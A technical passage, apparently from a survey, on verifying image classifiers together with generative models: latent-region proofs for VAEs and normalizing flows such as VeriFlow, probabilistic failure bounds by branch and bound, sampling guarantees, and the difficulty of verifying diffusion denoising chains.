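The size of the networks can't explain these differences. Changes that move the strokes of a digit were much harder to verify at large radii than changes that only alter its shading. The counts include only proofs, so some of the unproven cases may be real classifier errors and others may be timeouts.

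The classifier's training also affected how many cases could be proved. With sheared digits and a radius of 0.1, Wu and colleagues proved 62.4% of 500 cases for a normally trained classifier and 86.6% for one trained to expect shear. Two other classifiers had almost the same accuracy on generated digits, 78.7% and 79.5%, but Wu and colleagues proved 37.0% of cases for the first and 73.8% for the second. Comparing generators by the number of cases proved therefore requires using the same classifier for each.

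All of these radii are small for a model with eight latent values. A random latent vector typically lies about 2.8 standard deviations from the centre. The probability that all eight values fall within 0.157 of the centre is about six in 100 million, and the probability that they fall within 0.5 is still less than one in 2,000. A proof at these radii covers a narrow range of changes around the average change, much as the braking proofs cover little more than one image at each distance.

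### The sheared-digit benchmark today

The Marabou team turned this work into the sheared-digit competition benchmark, whose description has changed little since *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). In 2026, six tools decided all 72 cases, each with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. Even SuperSimple, which never splits, left only 11 cases undecided. Marabou did not enter that year, so these results don't depend on its refinement loop.

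The networks are also smaller than their parameter counts suggest. Ladner and colleagues list sizes from 342,000 to 855,000 parameters and 792 inputs, but 784 of those inputs are the pixels of the fixed image, so only eight vary. The lower parameter count matches the smallest generator and classifier in Wu and colleagues' study, which have 342,690 parameters between them. In that pair, 156,800 weights connect the fixed pixels to the first hidden layer, where they only add a constant to each neuron. The verifier must handle at most 264 unstable ReLUs and 784 sigmoids, whereas the greyscale braking generator alone has about 46,000 ReLUs.

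The competition's GAN benchmark was harder than the VAE benchmark, but some of its networks are far larger and some use attention, so the difference isn't evidence that VAE decoders are easier to verify. Mirman and colleagues verified much larger decoders, but only along line segments.

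## Does the invertibility of normalizing flows help the verifier?

Normalizing flows must be invertible, while GAN generators and VAE decoders need not be, but this doesn't directly help the verifier. The verifier only follows the composed network forwards, from latent vector to image to label, so invertibility doesn't tighten bounds or make neurons stable. It does help an engineer choose the latent region before the proof and compare that region with real images afterwards. The flows discussed here are stacks of coupling layers. Other flows follow a differential equation in many small steps and have more in common with diffusion models.

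### What the inverse provides

With a flow G, an engineer can compute the exact latent vector G⁻¹(x) of any image x. A VAE's encoder gives only an approximate one. A flow can also produce every possible image, so it has no gaps like the missing dashes in one of Katz and colleagues' runway generators. An image's latent vector can still lie outside the region Z, but the engineer can easily check this by computing G⁻¹(x).

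The inverse also gives every image a probability density:

p(x) = p_B(G⁻¹(x)) · |det J(x)|.

Here p_B is the density of the base distribution, from which the latent vectors come, and J is the matrix of derivatives of G⁻¹. The absolute value of J's determinant is the factor by which G⁻¹ scales a small volume around x. A GAN with four latent values has no such density, because its images form at most a four-dimensional surface in the space of all images. A VAE defines a density, but computing it requires integrating over all latent vectors.

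Invertibility requires the flow to have one latent value for each pixel value, or 784 for a 28×28 digit. Verifiers can handle 784 varying inputs in local robustness proofs, where each pixel changes only slightly, but a latent region that contains a useful share of all handwritten zeros is much wider.

### Additive and affine coupling layers

Call the part of the vector that a coupling layer leaves unchanged a, and the part it transforms b. An additive layer adds the output of an inner network f to b:

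(a, b) → (a, b + f(a)).

Subtracting f(a) inverts the layer, even if f itself has no inverse, because a is still available. If f is a ReLU network, the layer is piecewise affine, and a verifier can treat it like any other ReLU network with a direct connection for a and b.

An affine coupling layer also rescales b, using a second inner network s:

(a, b) → (a, b · e^{s(a)} + f(a)).

Despite its name, this layer is not piecewise affine, because it contains an exponential and multiplies two numbers that both vary over the latent region. Replacing the exponential with a piecewise affine function would still leave the product.

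Suppose a and b are single numbers between −1 and 1, with s(a) = a and f(a) = 0. The scale e^a then runs from 0.37 to 2.72. Even if the verifier uses the scale's exact range and the best two planes below the product, its lower bound can be too low by 1.18. An additive layer with f(a) = a computes a + b, for which linear bounds are exact.

Designers usually limit the scale to keep training stable. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke et al., 2025) describes one model that clips s(a) to between −1.9 and 1.9, so a single layer can multiply a value by anything from 0.15 to 6.7. That range is still wide enough to cause loose bounds, and stacking such layers makes them looser. A tool that branches on general nonlinear operations, such as α,β-CROWN, could in principle split on both the exponential and the product. Solvers that rely on exact affine pieces can't represent the layer exactly.

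### Why the determinant should be constant

The two layers also differ in their effect on volume. An additive layer shifts b by an amount that depends on a. Like sliding the cards in a deck sideways, this changes the shape but keeps the volume, so the determinant is 1 everywhere. An affine layer also scales b by a factor that depends on a, so its determinant varies from point to point.

Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *VeriFlow*, used this property to define latent regions by how typical their images are. They wanted the region to correspond to an upper density level set, the set of all images whose density exceeds a threshold t. If the determinant has the same absolute value κ everywhere, the density formula becomes

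p(G(z)) = κ · p_B(z).

An image G(z) therefore has density above t exactly when its latent vector z has density above t/κ. So the flow maps each upper density level set of the base distribution onto an upper density level set of the image distribution. The two sets have the same probability because the model generates an image by drawing z and applying G.

Let q be this probability, the share of the model's images that lie inside the set. q has the same meaning in the paper's definitions and in the conference poster by Abu Zaid and colleagues, but in the paper's description of its experiments this share is 1 − q.

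If its determinant is not constant, even an invertible, piecewise affine generator may not map the most likely latent vectors to the most likely images. For example, suppose a single latent variable z has density ½e^{−|z|}, which is highest at zero, and the generator has slope 10 between −1 and 1 and slope 1 elsewhere. The image density is 0.5/10 = 0.05 at z = 0 and ½e^{−2}, or about 0.068, at z = 2. The image at z = 2 is therefore more likely, even though its latent value is less likely.

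### How VeriFlow is built

VeriFlow is a stack of blocks, each consisting of an invertible affine map A, an additive coupling layer and the inverse map A⁻¹. The map A mixes the values before the coupling layer divides them into a and b, so different blocks can divide them differently. Within a block, the volume changes of A and A⁻¹ cancel. A final affine map lets the flow scale volumes by any constant factor.

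Abu Zaid and colleagues guarantee that A has an inverse by writing its matrix as the product of two triangular matrices with no zeros on their diagonals. A full matrix for 784 values would have about 615,000 entries, so they apply one small matrix at every pixel position instead.

Invertible linear maps can loosen interval bounds. For example, suppose A maps (x, y) to (x + y, x − y), where x and y both lie between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives each output the range −2 to 2. Applying A⁻¹ to those ranges then gives x and y the range −2 to 2, twice the true width, even though A⁻¹ exactly undoes A. Linear bounds avoid this loss.

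### From a density threshold to linear constraints

The base distribution determines the shape of the latent region. With the usual normal distribution, density depends on the sum of squares, so the level set is a round ball and its description needs a quadratic constraint. A Laplace distribution over d latent values has density

p_B(z) = 2^{−d} · e^{−(|z₁| + … + |z_d|)}.

The density is above a threshold exactly when |z₁| + … + |z_d| < r for some radius r. This set is called an L1 ball, a tilted square in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. A solver can describe it, with its boundary, by adding a variable u_i for each latent value and requiring

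u_i ≥ z_i, u_i ≥ −z_i and u₁ + … + u_d ≤ r.

For 784 latent values, that makes 1,569 linear inequalities. The engineer chooses q and looks up the radius r for which the ball has probability q.

In many dimensions, the radius barely depends on q. With 784 Laplace values, r is about 720 for q = 1% and 851 for q = 99%, so choosing only the densest 1% hardly shrinks the ball. The ball also has corners, such as (720, 0, …, 0), that are far from typical latent points, whose values have a size of about 1. In earlier experiments, the VeriFlow team found that solvers tended to pick counterexamples from such extreme points, where the flow often made poor images.

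To reduce this problem, they first draw the sum of the absolute values from a log-normal distribution and then choose a point with that sum at random. With 100 latent values, the ball for q = 1% has 31% of the median radius, compared with 78% for the Laplace distribution. The density falls again very close to the origin, so the level set has a small hole there. For the settings they used, the density peaks where the sum is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. A proof for the whole ball still covers the level set.

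### A cube inside the ball

Many verification tools accept only a box as the input region. A short calculation, which is not in the VeriFlow paper, shows how poorly a box fits an L1 ball.

The largest cube centred in a ball of radius r has a corner at (r/d, …, r/d), because the coordinates there add up to r. Its sides have length 2r/d and its volume is (2r/d)^d. The volume of the ball is (2r)^d/d!. The cube therefore fills this share of the ball:

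(2r/d)^d ÷ (2r)^d/d! = d!/d^d.

The smallest cube that contains the ball has sides of length 2r, so the ball fills 1/d! of it.

| Latent values | Share of the ball inside the inner cube | Share of the outer cube inside the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.0000003 |
| 100 | 9 × 10⁻⁴³ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |

A proof over the inner cube leaves out almost all of the ball's volume. The outer cube contains the whole ball, but a proof over it must also hold for a far larger set of latent vectors that the engineer meant to exclude. The inner cube holds a larger share of the ball's probability than of its volume, because the density is highest near the centre, but that share is still only about 0.2% with ten Laplace values and q = 1%.

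Zonotopes don't solve the problem in general. The L1 ball isn't a zonotope in three or more dimensions, because it has triangular faces and a zonotope's faces must be symmetric about their centres.

Linear bound propagation can avoid boxes. Once it has a lower bound of the form c₀ + c₁z₁ + … + c_d z_d on the margin, the minimum over the L1 ball is exactly

c₀ − r · max|c_i|.

The minimum over the outer cube is c₀ − r · (|c₁| + … + |c_d|), where the amount subtracted from c₀ can be up to d times as large as it is over the ball. The verifier also needs bounds for each ReLU inside the network, which it can compute over the ball in the same way. Branching on latent values is more awkward with an L1 ball than with a box, because cutting the ball doesn't produce two smaller regions of the same shape.

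Another option is a base distribution whose density depends only on the largest absolute latent value. Abu Zaid and colleagues point out on their poster that the level set is then exactly a box. In their early trials, however, this choice made it harder to fit the data well. They used the L1 version in their main verification experiment.

### How well the model matches real digits

A flow's inverse makes it easier to test how well the flow's distribution matches real images. Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a separate flow for each digit, ran real digit images backwards through the flows, and compared the resulting latent vectors with the base distribution.

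The sizes of the latent vectors, measured by the sum of absolute values, matched the expected distribution well. For the digit zero, the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions was 0.0375, too small to be statistically significant. Results for the other digits were similar, although not all of them met the test's criterion.

The latent vectors did not have the directions expected of a correct model, in which each latent value is positive as often as negative. Only about half of the 784 dimensions passed a test for this. A second test checked whether the vectors were spread evenly over all directions after their signs and sizes had been removed. The vectors failed it, with a p-value of practically zero.

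Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that a level set contains about the right share of real digits but probably also contains unrealistic images, in directions where no real digit lies. A proof over such a set is still valid but covers more images than necessary. A counterexample may be an artefact of the flow.

If the sizes are slightly off, the engineer can adjust r until the ball contains a share q of a set of held-out digits. A proof then covers at least those digits and infinitely many variants, but they need not be the most typical digits. Density is also an imperfect measure of realism. VeriFlow works on pixels, and according to *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, flows trained directly on pixels tend to learn generic low-level regularities, and anomaly detectors work better when the flow takes features from another network as input.

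Level sets nevertheless make counterexamples more informative. On digits reduced to 10×10 pixels, the team searched for images that a classifier labelled as a particular digit with low confidence. Without a flow, the solver returned noise, but when they restricted the search to the densest 1% of the flow's distribution, it returned images resembling the digits 7 and 8. They also searched an outer shell of the latent space for unusual images that the classifier labelled with high confidence, and found oddly drawn digits. A shell is harder to encode than a ball because it has a hole in the middle, but solvers can express the absolute values in its definition with ReLUs.

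### One proof in place of many

A single proof over a level set could replace many local robustness proofs. Abu Zaid and colleagues propose a property called global robustness, which requires the classifier to give G(z) and x′ the same label for every latent vector z in the level set and every image x′ within ε of G(z). Proving this for a level set that contains 90% of a dataset would establish local robustness for that 90%.

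They tested the idea on 28×28 images of zeros, using a flow with one coupling block and a two-layer ReLU classifier with 91% accuracy. The query needs two copies of the classifier, one for each image. They ran it in Marabou because α,β-CROWN did not support this kind of specification. They used both tools for the single-image checks.

With ε = 0.001, Marabou proved global robustness in 3.7 seconds. In the same time, Marabou completed about 170 local robustness proofs and α,β-CROWN completed about 160. The MNIST test set has around 1,000 images of each digit, so one global proof could save time if it covered the whole level set.

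Abu Zaid and colleagues restricted the latent vectors to a small box near the centre, which held less than 1% of the intended set, because Marabou behaved erratically with several networks in one query. They took the images for the local proofs from the same box instead of from MNIST, and they acknowledge that the running times may be optimistic. The experiment compares one proof over a small box with many proofs inside it, and does not establish that a single proof can cover a substantial share of real zeros.

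The proof was also easy because it covered only very small changes to the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image. With ε = 0.1, the classifier was not robust and the solver looked for a counterexample instead. The global search then took about as long as 23 local searches in Marabou or 7 in α,β-CROWN.

Covering the full set may be impossible even with a faster verifier. A flow is continuous, so the images from a ball or a box form one connected set, and any two of them can be linked through the set in steps shorter than ε. Global robustness requires the label to stay the same at each step, so the classifier must give the entire set a single label. One misclassified zero makes the property false, even if the classifier is locally robust around it. With a classifier that is 91% accurate over all digits, a level set containing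 nearly every zero would probably include such an image. For the same reason, the property could hold for a flow trained on all ten digits only on a set that the classifier labels as one digit.

Global robustness is therefore a stronger requirement than the basic composed property, which is that C(G(z)) = 0 for every z in the level set. The composed property should be easier to check because it involves only one copy of the classifier and no x′.

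### Marabou and ERAN on wider regions

The VeriFlow team tested the composed property in their earlier work on 10×10 digits. The flow had three additive coupling layers with 100 neurons each, and the classifiers had between one and 15 layers. They merged the flow and classifier into one network and tried to prove that the classifier labeled every image from part of the densest 1% as a zero. They used two tools, Marabou and ERAN, and ran ERAN with zonotope propagation and no splitting.

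For a small latent region, running time grew roughly in proportion to the classifier's depth. Marabou took up to 70 times as long as ERAN, but both finished within seconds. With the one-layer classifier, Marabou's time rose steeply as the region widened, and it reached the 200-second limit on a region that ERAN verified in 20 milliseconds.

Marabou ran out of time on the wider region, even though it is complete and ERAN's method is not. The team suspects that when the region is small, Marabou's initial bound propagation fixes most neurons as active or inactive, leaving little to search. On a wider region, more neurons stay unstable and the search grows. ERAN needed no search because its bounds were tight enough to prove the property. If they had been too loose, neither tool would have decided it within the time limit.

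These experiments also cover only part of a level set, because ERAN's zonotopes could not represent the full L1 ball. VeriFlow seems to be the only flow verified together with a classifier between 2024 and 2026, so no published proof covers a flow's complete level set.

### What a constant determinant costs

A constant determinant makes a flow's level sets easy to describe, but it also limits what the flow can learn. *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* (Draxler, Wahl and colleagues, 2024) proves that such flows cannot approximate every distribution, however large the networks. For some distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which flows usually minimize in training, stays above a fixed positive value. Affine coupling layers avoid this limitation under the paper's measure of convergence.

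They also prove that a smooth flow with a constant determinant has exactly as many density peaks as its base distribution. With a single-peaked base, the flow cannot fully separate two clusters of images and leaves a thin bridge of fairly high density between them. VeriFlow's level sets have a similar problem. An L1 ball is connected, so the flow maps it to one connected set of images, even if the real digits fall into separate groups, such as sevens with and without a crossbar. A verifier may then find a counterexample on the bridge between groups, where no real digit lies.

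Draxler and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to learn how far the latent vectors lie from the origin, which corrects the densities without adding peaks. VeriFlow's adjustable distribution of these distances serves this purpose. The second is to use a base distribution with several peaks. The latent region could then consist of separate pieces, which the engineer could check with one query each.

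It is unclear how much the restriction hurts performance in practice. On all 13 image datasets tested, VeriFlow assigned higher densities to the images than MACow, an earlier flow with a constant determinant. But Abu Zaid and colleagues used a different base distribution and learning rate for MACow, and they did not compare VeriFlow with an affine flow.

*On Uniformly Scaling Flows* compares additive and affine coupling on artificial data with two clusters. Both flows estimated densities about equally well in up to 128 dimensions. In the additive flow, images with higher density always had latent vectors closer to the centre, as the theory predicts. This relationship no longer held in the affine flow at 128 dimensions, where training also became numerically unstable.

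The study then replaced affine layers with additive ones in three detectors of defects in industrial products. A score of 100 means that a detector ranks every defective item above every normal one, and 50 is chance. On one collection of images, the average score rose from 72.5 to 90.8 for one detector and from 92.7 to 94.5 for another, and fell slightly from 91.3 to 91.0 for the third. The additive flows were at least competitive, but these detectors feed features from another network into the flow and never generate images, so the results don't establish that an additive flow can generate realistic photographs.

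### Using fewer latent values

A flow needs at least as many latent values as outputs, but it can output a short vector instead of an image. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* combines an additive flow with a VAE. The flow maps a short random vector to a VAE latent vector of the same length, and the decoder turns that into an image. A verifier would analyze the flow, decoder and classifier as one network, with perhaps a few dozen inputs instead of one for each pixel value.

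The flow would help with a common weakness of VAEs, whose encoded images may not follow the simple distribution that training assumes. A ball in the flow's input space would correspond to the densest region of the learned latent distribution. But this level-set property holds only in the VAE's latent space. The decoder can map a dense latent region to unlikely images, and a photograph that the decoder cannot reproduce has no exact latent vector. The study used the combined model to detect anomalies and did not verify it.

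## What happens to the guarantee when generation is random?

A GAN, a VAE or a flow makes a new image each time because a program draws a new latent vector z from a known distribution. The generator itself is deterministic, so the same z always gives the same image. A proof that C(G(z)) = c for every z in Z therefore holds regardless of how the program draws z. The distribution matters only for working out how often the classifier is right.

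When a system adds noise during or after image generation, one latent vector can lead to many images. StyleGAN adds noise inside its layers, and some diffusion models add it at each denoising step. A system that uses a VAE adds noise after the decoder has run if it samples images from the decoder's output distribution, written p(x|z) in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). In all these cases, the statement C(G(z)) = c has no definite meaning until the engineer decides how to treat the noise.

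### Fixing the noise, bounding it, or bounding the risk

Suppose a decoder outputs a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for each pixel. A sampled image is

x = μ(z) + σ(z)·e,

where e contains one standard normal number per pixel and the multiplication is value by value.

The easiest option is to set e to zero, but the proof then covers only the mean image. For example, suppose an image is a single pixel p with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1, and the margin is p − 0.5. The mean image has a margin of 0.1, so the property holds, but 16% of sampled images get the wrong label.

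Another option is to limit each value of e to a range from −b to b and treat e as extra inputs. The verifier must then prove the property for every z in Z and every permitted e. For a 28×28 image, this adds 784 inputs to a decoder that may have only eight latent values. If σ depends on z, the network also multiplies σ by e while both vary, which loosens the bounds as in an affine coupling layer.

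This worst-case proof can require a far larger margin than the engineer needs. Suppose the margin is M + w(e₁ + … + e₇₈₄) for some small positive weight w. The standard deviation of the sum is √784 = 28, so the margin has a standard deviation of 28w. With b = 4.4, the box contains about 99% of noise draws, but it also contains the point where the noise at every pixel is −4.4. The proof therefore requires M to exceed 3,450w, or 123 standard deviations. If M were only three standard deviations, the classifier would fail on 0.13% of images.

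The remaining option is to prove an upper bound on the probability of failure. The probability can be over the latent draw, the image noise or both. Such a bound can hold even when rare failures make a worst-case property false.

### How much probability a box holds

An ordinary worst-case proof already gives a bound on the failure probability. If the property holds for every latent vector in a box, only vectors outside the box can fail, so the failure probability is at most the probability of landing outside. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, give the general formula for a normal distribution and any box. For d standard normal values, each limited to c standard deviations either way, it reduces to

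P(box) = erf(c/√2)^d,

where erf is the error function. The table shows the result for several sizes.

| Latent values | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 99.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 63% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 76% | 99.4% |
| 784 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴% | 12% | 95% |

A proof over the box with c = 2 limits the failure probability to 9% when there are two latent values, but only to 99% when there are 100, because a typical vector of 100 values has four or five beyond two standard deviations and so nearly always falls outside the box. For 100 values, widening the box to c = 3 lowers the limit to 24%, and c = 4 lowers it to 0.6%, but at c = 4 the verifier has to handle a region twice as wide as the original along every axis.

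*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee et al., 2025) extends this argument to a latent distribution that is itself uncertain. An attacker who can alter the image entering a VAE's encoder can make the encoder output many different latent distributions. Xu et al. choose a box that holds at least 1 − δ of the probability under every one of them, then bound the decoder's error over the box as for any deterministic network. The error stays below that bound with probability at least 1 − δ. They use the bound during training to make the VAE easier to certify.

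Truncation can also change the generator. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues, 2025) restricts a generator to its verified latent regions, keeping the relative likelihood of any two remaining latent vectors the same. This suits a planner, which can avoid bad plans. It would be misleading for a generator that stands in for a camera, because removing the images that a classifier gets wrong does not stop the camera from taking them.

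### Using the shape of the bell curve

A proof over a box ignores how the probability is distributed inside it. *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues, 2018) uses that distribution to bound the probability of failure, even when the worst-case property fails on the box. Its property is still partly worst-case, because the failure probability must stay below a limit for every value of a condition. For the generator of car images, the condition could be any distance in a range, with the latent values left random.

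Their method first finds a linear lower bound on the margin, m(z) ≥ a + v·z, which holds for every z in the box and every permitted condition. Because z is normal, a + v·z is normal too, with mean a and standard deviation ‖v‖. The failure probability is therefore at most

Φ(−a/‖v‖) + P(z outside the box),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t.

Suppose there are two latent values, the box extends three standard deviations either way, and the bound is m ≥ 1.5 + 0.3z₁ − 0.4z₂. At the worst corner the bound is −0.6, which is too weak for a worst-case proof. But the coefficient vector v has length 0.5, so the linear bound falls below zero with probability Φ(−3), or 0.13%. The latent values fall outside the box with probability 0.54%. Adding the two gives a failure probability of at most 0.67%. A wider box would reduce the 0.54% but usually loosen the linear bound.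 Dvijotham and colleagues adjust the box and the bound together by gradient descent.

The method was designed with VAE decoders in mind but tested on a neural process, a model that predicts a distribution over curves from a few known points. Its decoder had three hidden layers of 64 ReLUs, and it was trained on cumulative distribution functions, which never decrease. For input intervals of width 0.02, the method computed limits that the model's output satisfies with at least 99% probability. These limits generally rose along the curve, as they should. The experiment involved no images and no classifier.

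With hundreds of noise values, a box makes the bounds on the hidden neurons very loose. *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026) describes a way to avoid the box for a network that checks the fit of statistical models and receives normally distributed noise. Each bound on a hidden neuron is linear in the noise, so the method sets the limit 4.47 standard deviations from the mean and accepts a tiny chance of error. The 3,200 units share a total error probability of 2.5%, and the final output has another 2.5%, which gives a 95% guarantee. In the example with 784 equal weights, this limit would be about 125w from the mean, compared with 3,450w for the box.

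### Random layers

Verifying a generator with internal noise requires a method that handles random layers. The method in *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) allows randomness in the input and in every layer, and can prove a property for a whole set of input distributions at once.

Their method generalizes Lagrangian duality, a standard way to bound an optimization problem by turning its constraints into penalties. The usual penalties are linear, but theirs can be any function of a layer's activations. Penalties let the bound use information about probability. Suppose a noisy pixel Y lies between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 0.8, and the classifier gives a wrong label the score (1 − Y)². A worst-case check has to allow Y = 0, where the score is 1. Adding Y as a penalty gives (1 − Y)² + Y, which is never more than 1, so the average score is at most 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

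In a real network, the method assigns a penalty function to each layer, finds the worst case for each layer separately and adds the results. Any choice of penalties gives a sound bound, and the method searches for good penalties using gradient descent. For properties about an average, the best penalties give the exact answer, but finding them is intractable in general.

Berrada and colleagues tested the method on classifiers with random weights or randomly disabled neurons, and on ordinary classifiers with noisy inputs. One test measured how well a network with 9,972 neurons detected images unlike its training data, with noise of up to 0.04 per pixel. A perfect detector would score 100%, and random guessing would score 50%. The verifier guaranteed a score of at least 5.4% using only the range of the noise, 5.6% when it also used the average, and 23.2% when it also used a limit on how often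 large values occur. The first calculation took four minutes and the last took about 16.

The gain is large, but 23.2% is still a weak guarantee. For Berrada and colleagues' largest network with randomly disabled neurons, the guaranteed score was 29.5%, while the strongest attack they tried reduced the score only to 67.4%, so the true worst case lies somewhere between the two. The method also needs noise with a limited range, so an engineer would have to cut off the tails of a VAE decoder's Gaussian noise before applying it. The researchers did not test any generators.

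### Adding up the verified boxes

Branch and bound can narrow the range of possible failure probabilities step by step. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) divides the input space into boxes and uses linear bounds to sort them into boxes where the property always holds, boxes where it always fails and undecided boxes. If these have total probabilities of 90%, 2% and 8%, the failure probability is between 2% and 10%. The algorithm then splits the most probable undecided boxes and repeats. ApproxLine bounds the probability in a similar way along a line segment.

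The lower and upper bounds on the probability are sound at every stage, apart from rounding errors. Boetius and colleagues also prove that the bounds converge to the true probability under mild conditions. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, the bounds on the failure rate were 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, and 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. The true rate was 1.43%, which another tool took almost nine hours to compute exactly.

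Li and colleagues instead choose the splits by sampling points near the boundary between success and failure, then fitting a regression tree, a set of nested yes/no splits, to find large boxes on either side. The table gives the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the probability, in percentage points. The two studies used different input distributions and hardware, so their speeds are not directly comparable.

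| Method and network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boetius and colleagues, ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.2–0.6 | 1 hour |
| Li and colleagues, ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 1.5–7.6 | 47 seconds to 6.4 minutes |
| Li and colleagues, rocket landing | 9 | 100 | 8–65 | 13–34 seconds |

The gap grew sharply with nine inputs even though the network was smaller. Li and colleagues stopped splitting the rocket controller's boxes once each held less than 0.1% of the probability, so a gap of 65 points means more than 600 boxes were still undecided. A longer run would narrow the gap, but they acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow very rapidly as inputs are added. Boetius and colleagues ran into a similar limit with networks that predict income from census data. Their method solved problems with up to seven inputs in under 30 minutes, but the problem with eight took more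 than an hour.

Network size had little effect in their tests with four inputs, even with 10,000 neurons in one layer, but they caution that the larger networks may not have learned more complicated decision boundaries. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) proves converging bounds on the whole distribution of a network's output but leaves larger networks to future work.

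None of these studies was designed to verify an image generator, but *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) compares several probabilistic methods on problems from the annual competition, including LinearizeNN, which uses the four-input runway generator and controller. Boetius and colleagues' method decided all 60 cases in an average of 0.08 seconds, so a sound probability bound is practical for a small generator with few inputs.

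Wang and Tsiotras wanted to handle many more inputs, so their own method splits on unstable ReLUs. Fixing a ReLU as on or off cuts the input space along a slanted boundary, so the pieces are not boxes and no simple formula gives their probabilities. The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks in theory, but in practice Wang and Tsiotras estimate these probabilities by sampling, with a confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases.

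They tested it on digit classifiers with 784 noisy pixels to check whether the label stays correct with at least 95% probability. The noise was small, and each case had a two-minute limit. The better of their two versions decided every case for a network with two layers of 256 neurons and 57% of cases for one with ten layers of 1,024. Splitting the input space decided 33% of cases for the smaller network and 7% for the larger one. ReLU splitting therefore looks more promising for a flow or for a decoder with noise on every pixel, but no one has yet tested it on either.

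### What sampling can guarantee

An engineer can also estimate the failure rate without a verifier, by drawing latent vectors and image noise at random, generating the images and counting the mistakes. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If 3,000 draws produce no failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. When some draws fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a suitable interval. *Lumos* (2025) describes the same procedure for language models, which have far too many possible inputs to check one by one.

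The number of draws does not depend on the number of layers, neurons, latent values or pixels. A larger network takes longer to run, but 3,000 images are still enough for this guarantee. The generator can use any activation function and any kind of noise. Raising the confidence to 99.99% takes only about 9,200 draws. Showing a lower failure rate can take far more, since the engineer needs about three million draws without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

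Sampling can also be more precise than a sound method. For the ACAS Xu network with a failure rate of 1.43%, 10,000 draws would give a 95% interval about 0.5 percentage points wide, slightly narrower than the bounds a sound method reaches in an hour. The sound bounds, however, are certain to hold. With sampling at 95% confidence, a classifier that fails slightly more than 0.1% of the time has almost a 5% chance of passing the test. An engineer who tests hundreds of properties this way should expect some false assurances, unless each test uses a stricter confidence level.

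A low failure rate also doesn't rule out a region of latent space where the classifier always fails. If that region has a probability of one in 100,000, 3,000 draws will miss it 97% of the time. A controller that received 20 independent images per second would get an image from it about once every 83 minutes. Sampling over all distances to a car gives only an average, so the classifier could still be unreliable at one particular distance. A worst-case proof over the whole latent region being verified would exclude both problems.

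A partial proof can make sampling more informative. Suppose a verifier proves the property on a box that contains 76% of the probability in a 100-dimensional latent distribution. The engineer can then sample only from outside the box. If 3,000 of those draws produce no failure, the failure rate outside the box is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Because only 24% of the probability lies outside, the overall failure rate is then below 0.024% with the same confidence.

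A worst-case proof only requires that the images generated from Z include those the camera will take. A failure probability, whether soundly bounded or estimated by sampling, is meaningful only if the generator also produces each kind of image about as often as the camera does. If fog appears in 1% of generated images but 20% of real ones, a classifier that fails only in fog will fail 20 times as often as the calculation suggests. Berrada and colleagues warn that a poor model of the uncertainty can make a system seem more reliable than it is, and neither a sound bound nor a larger sample corrects that error.

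## Can the denoising steps of a diffusion model be verified with a classifier?

A verifier can prove properties of a short chain of denoising steps, but no published proof seems to cover a full chain joined to an image classifier. The closest result is for short vehicle paths generated in six steps, and each check took about two hours. Diffusion models are hard to verify because they run a large network many times for each image. Those that work directly on pixels also need at least as many noise values as the image has pixel values.

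### One denoising step

During training, a program mixes a clean image x_0 with noise e, which contains one standard normal number per pixel:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e.

The number a_t falls from 1 at t = 0 to almost 0 at t = T, where hardly any of the image remains. The denoiser E(x_t, t) learns to estimate the noise e. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise x_T and uses these estimates to remove the noise a little at a time. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) writes out the steps of two common samplers in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

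DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model) is deterministic after the first draw of noise. At each step it estimates the clean image,

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · E(x_t, t)) / √a_t,

and mixes that estimate with a smaller amount of the estimated noise:

x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − a_{t−1}) · E(x_t, t).

DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model) adds fresh noise z_t as it goes. Writing r_t for a_t/a_{t−1}, its step is

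x_{t−1} = (x_t − (1 − r_t)/√(1 − a_t) · E(x_t, t)) / √r_t + s_t · z_t.

The strength s_t is a fixed number for each step and is zero at the last step. Apart from E, both formulas use only addition and multiplication by constants, which a verifier can represent exactly.

### The unrolled network

With T steps, the composed network contains T copies of the denoiser followed by the classifier. For a 28×28 greyscale image, the DDIM version has 784 inputs, all from the starting noise. A DDPM with 1,000 steps adds another 784 at every step except the last, for a total of 784,000.

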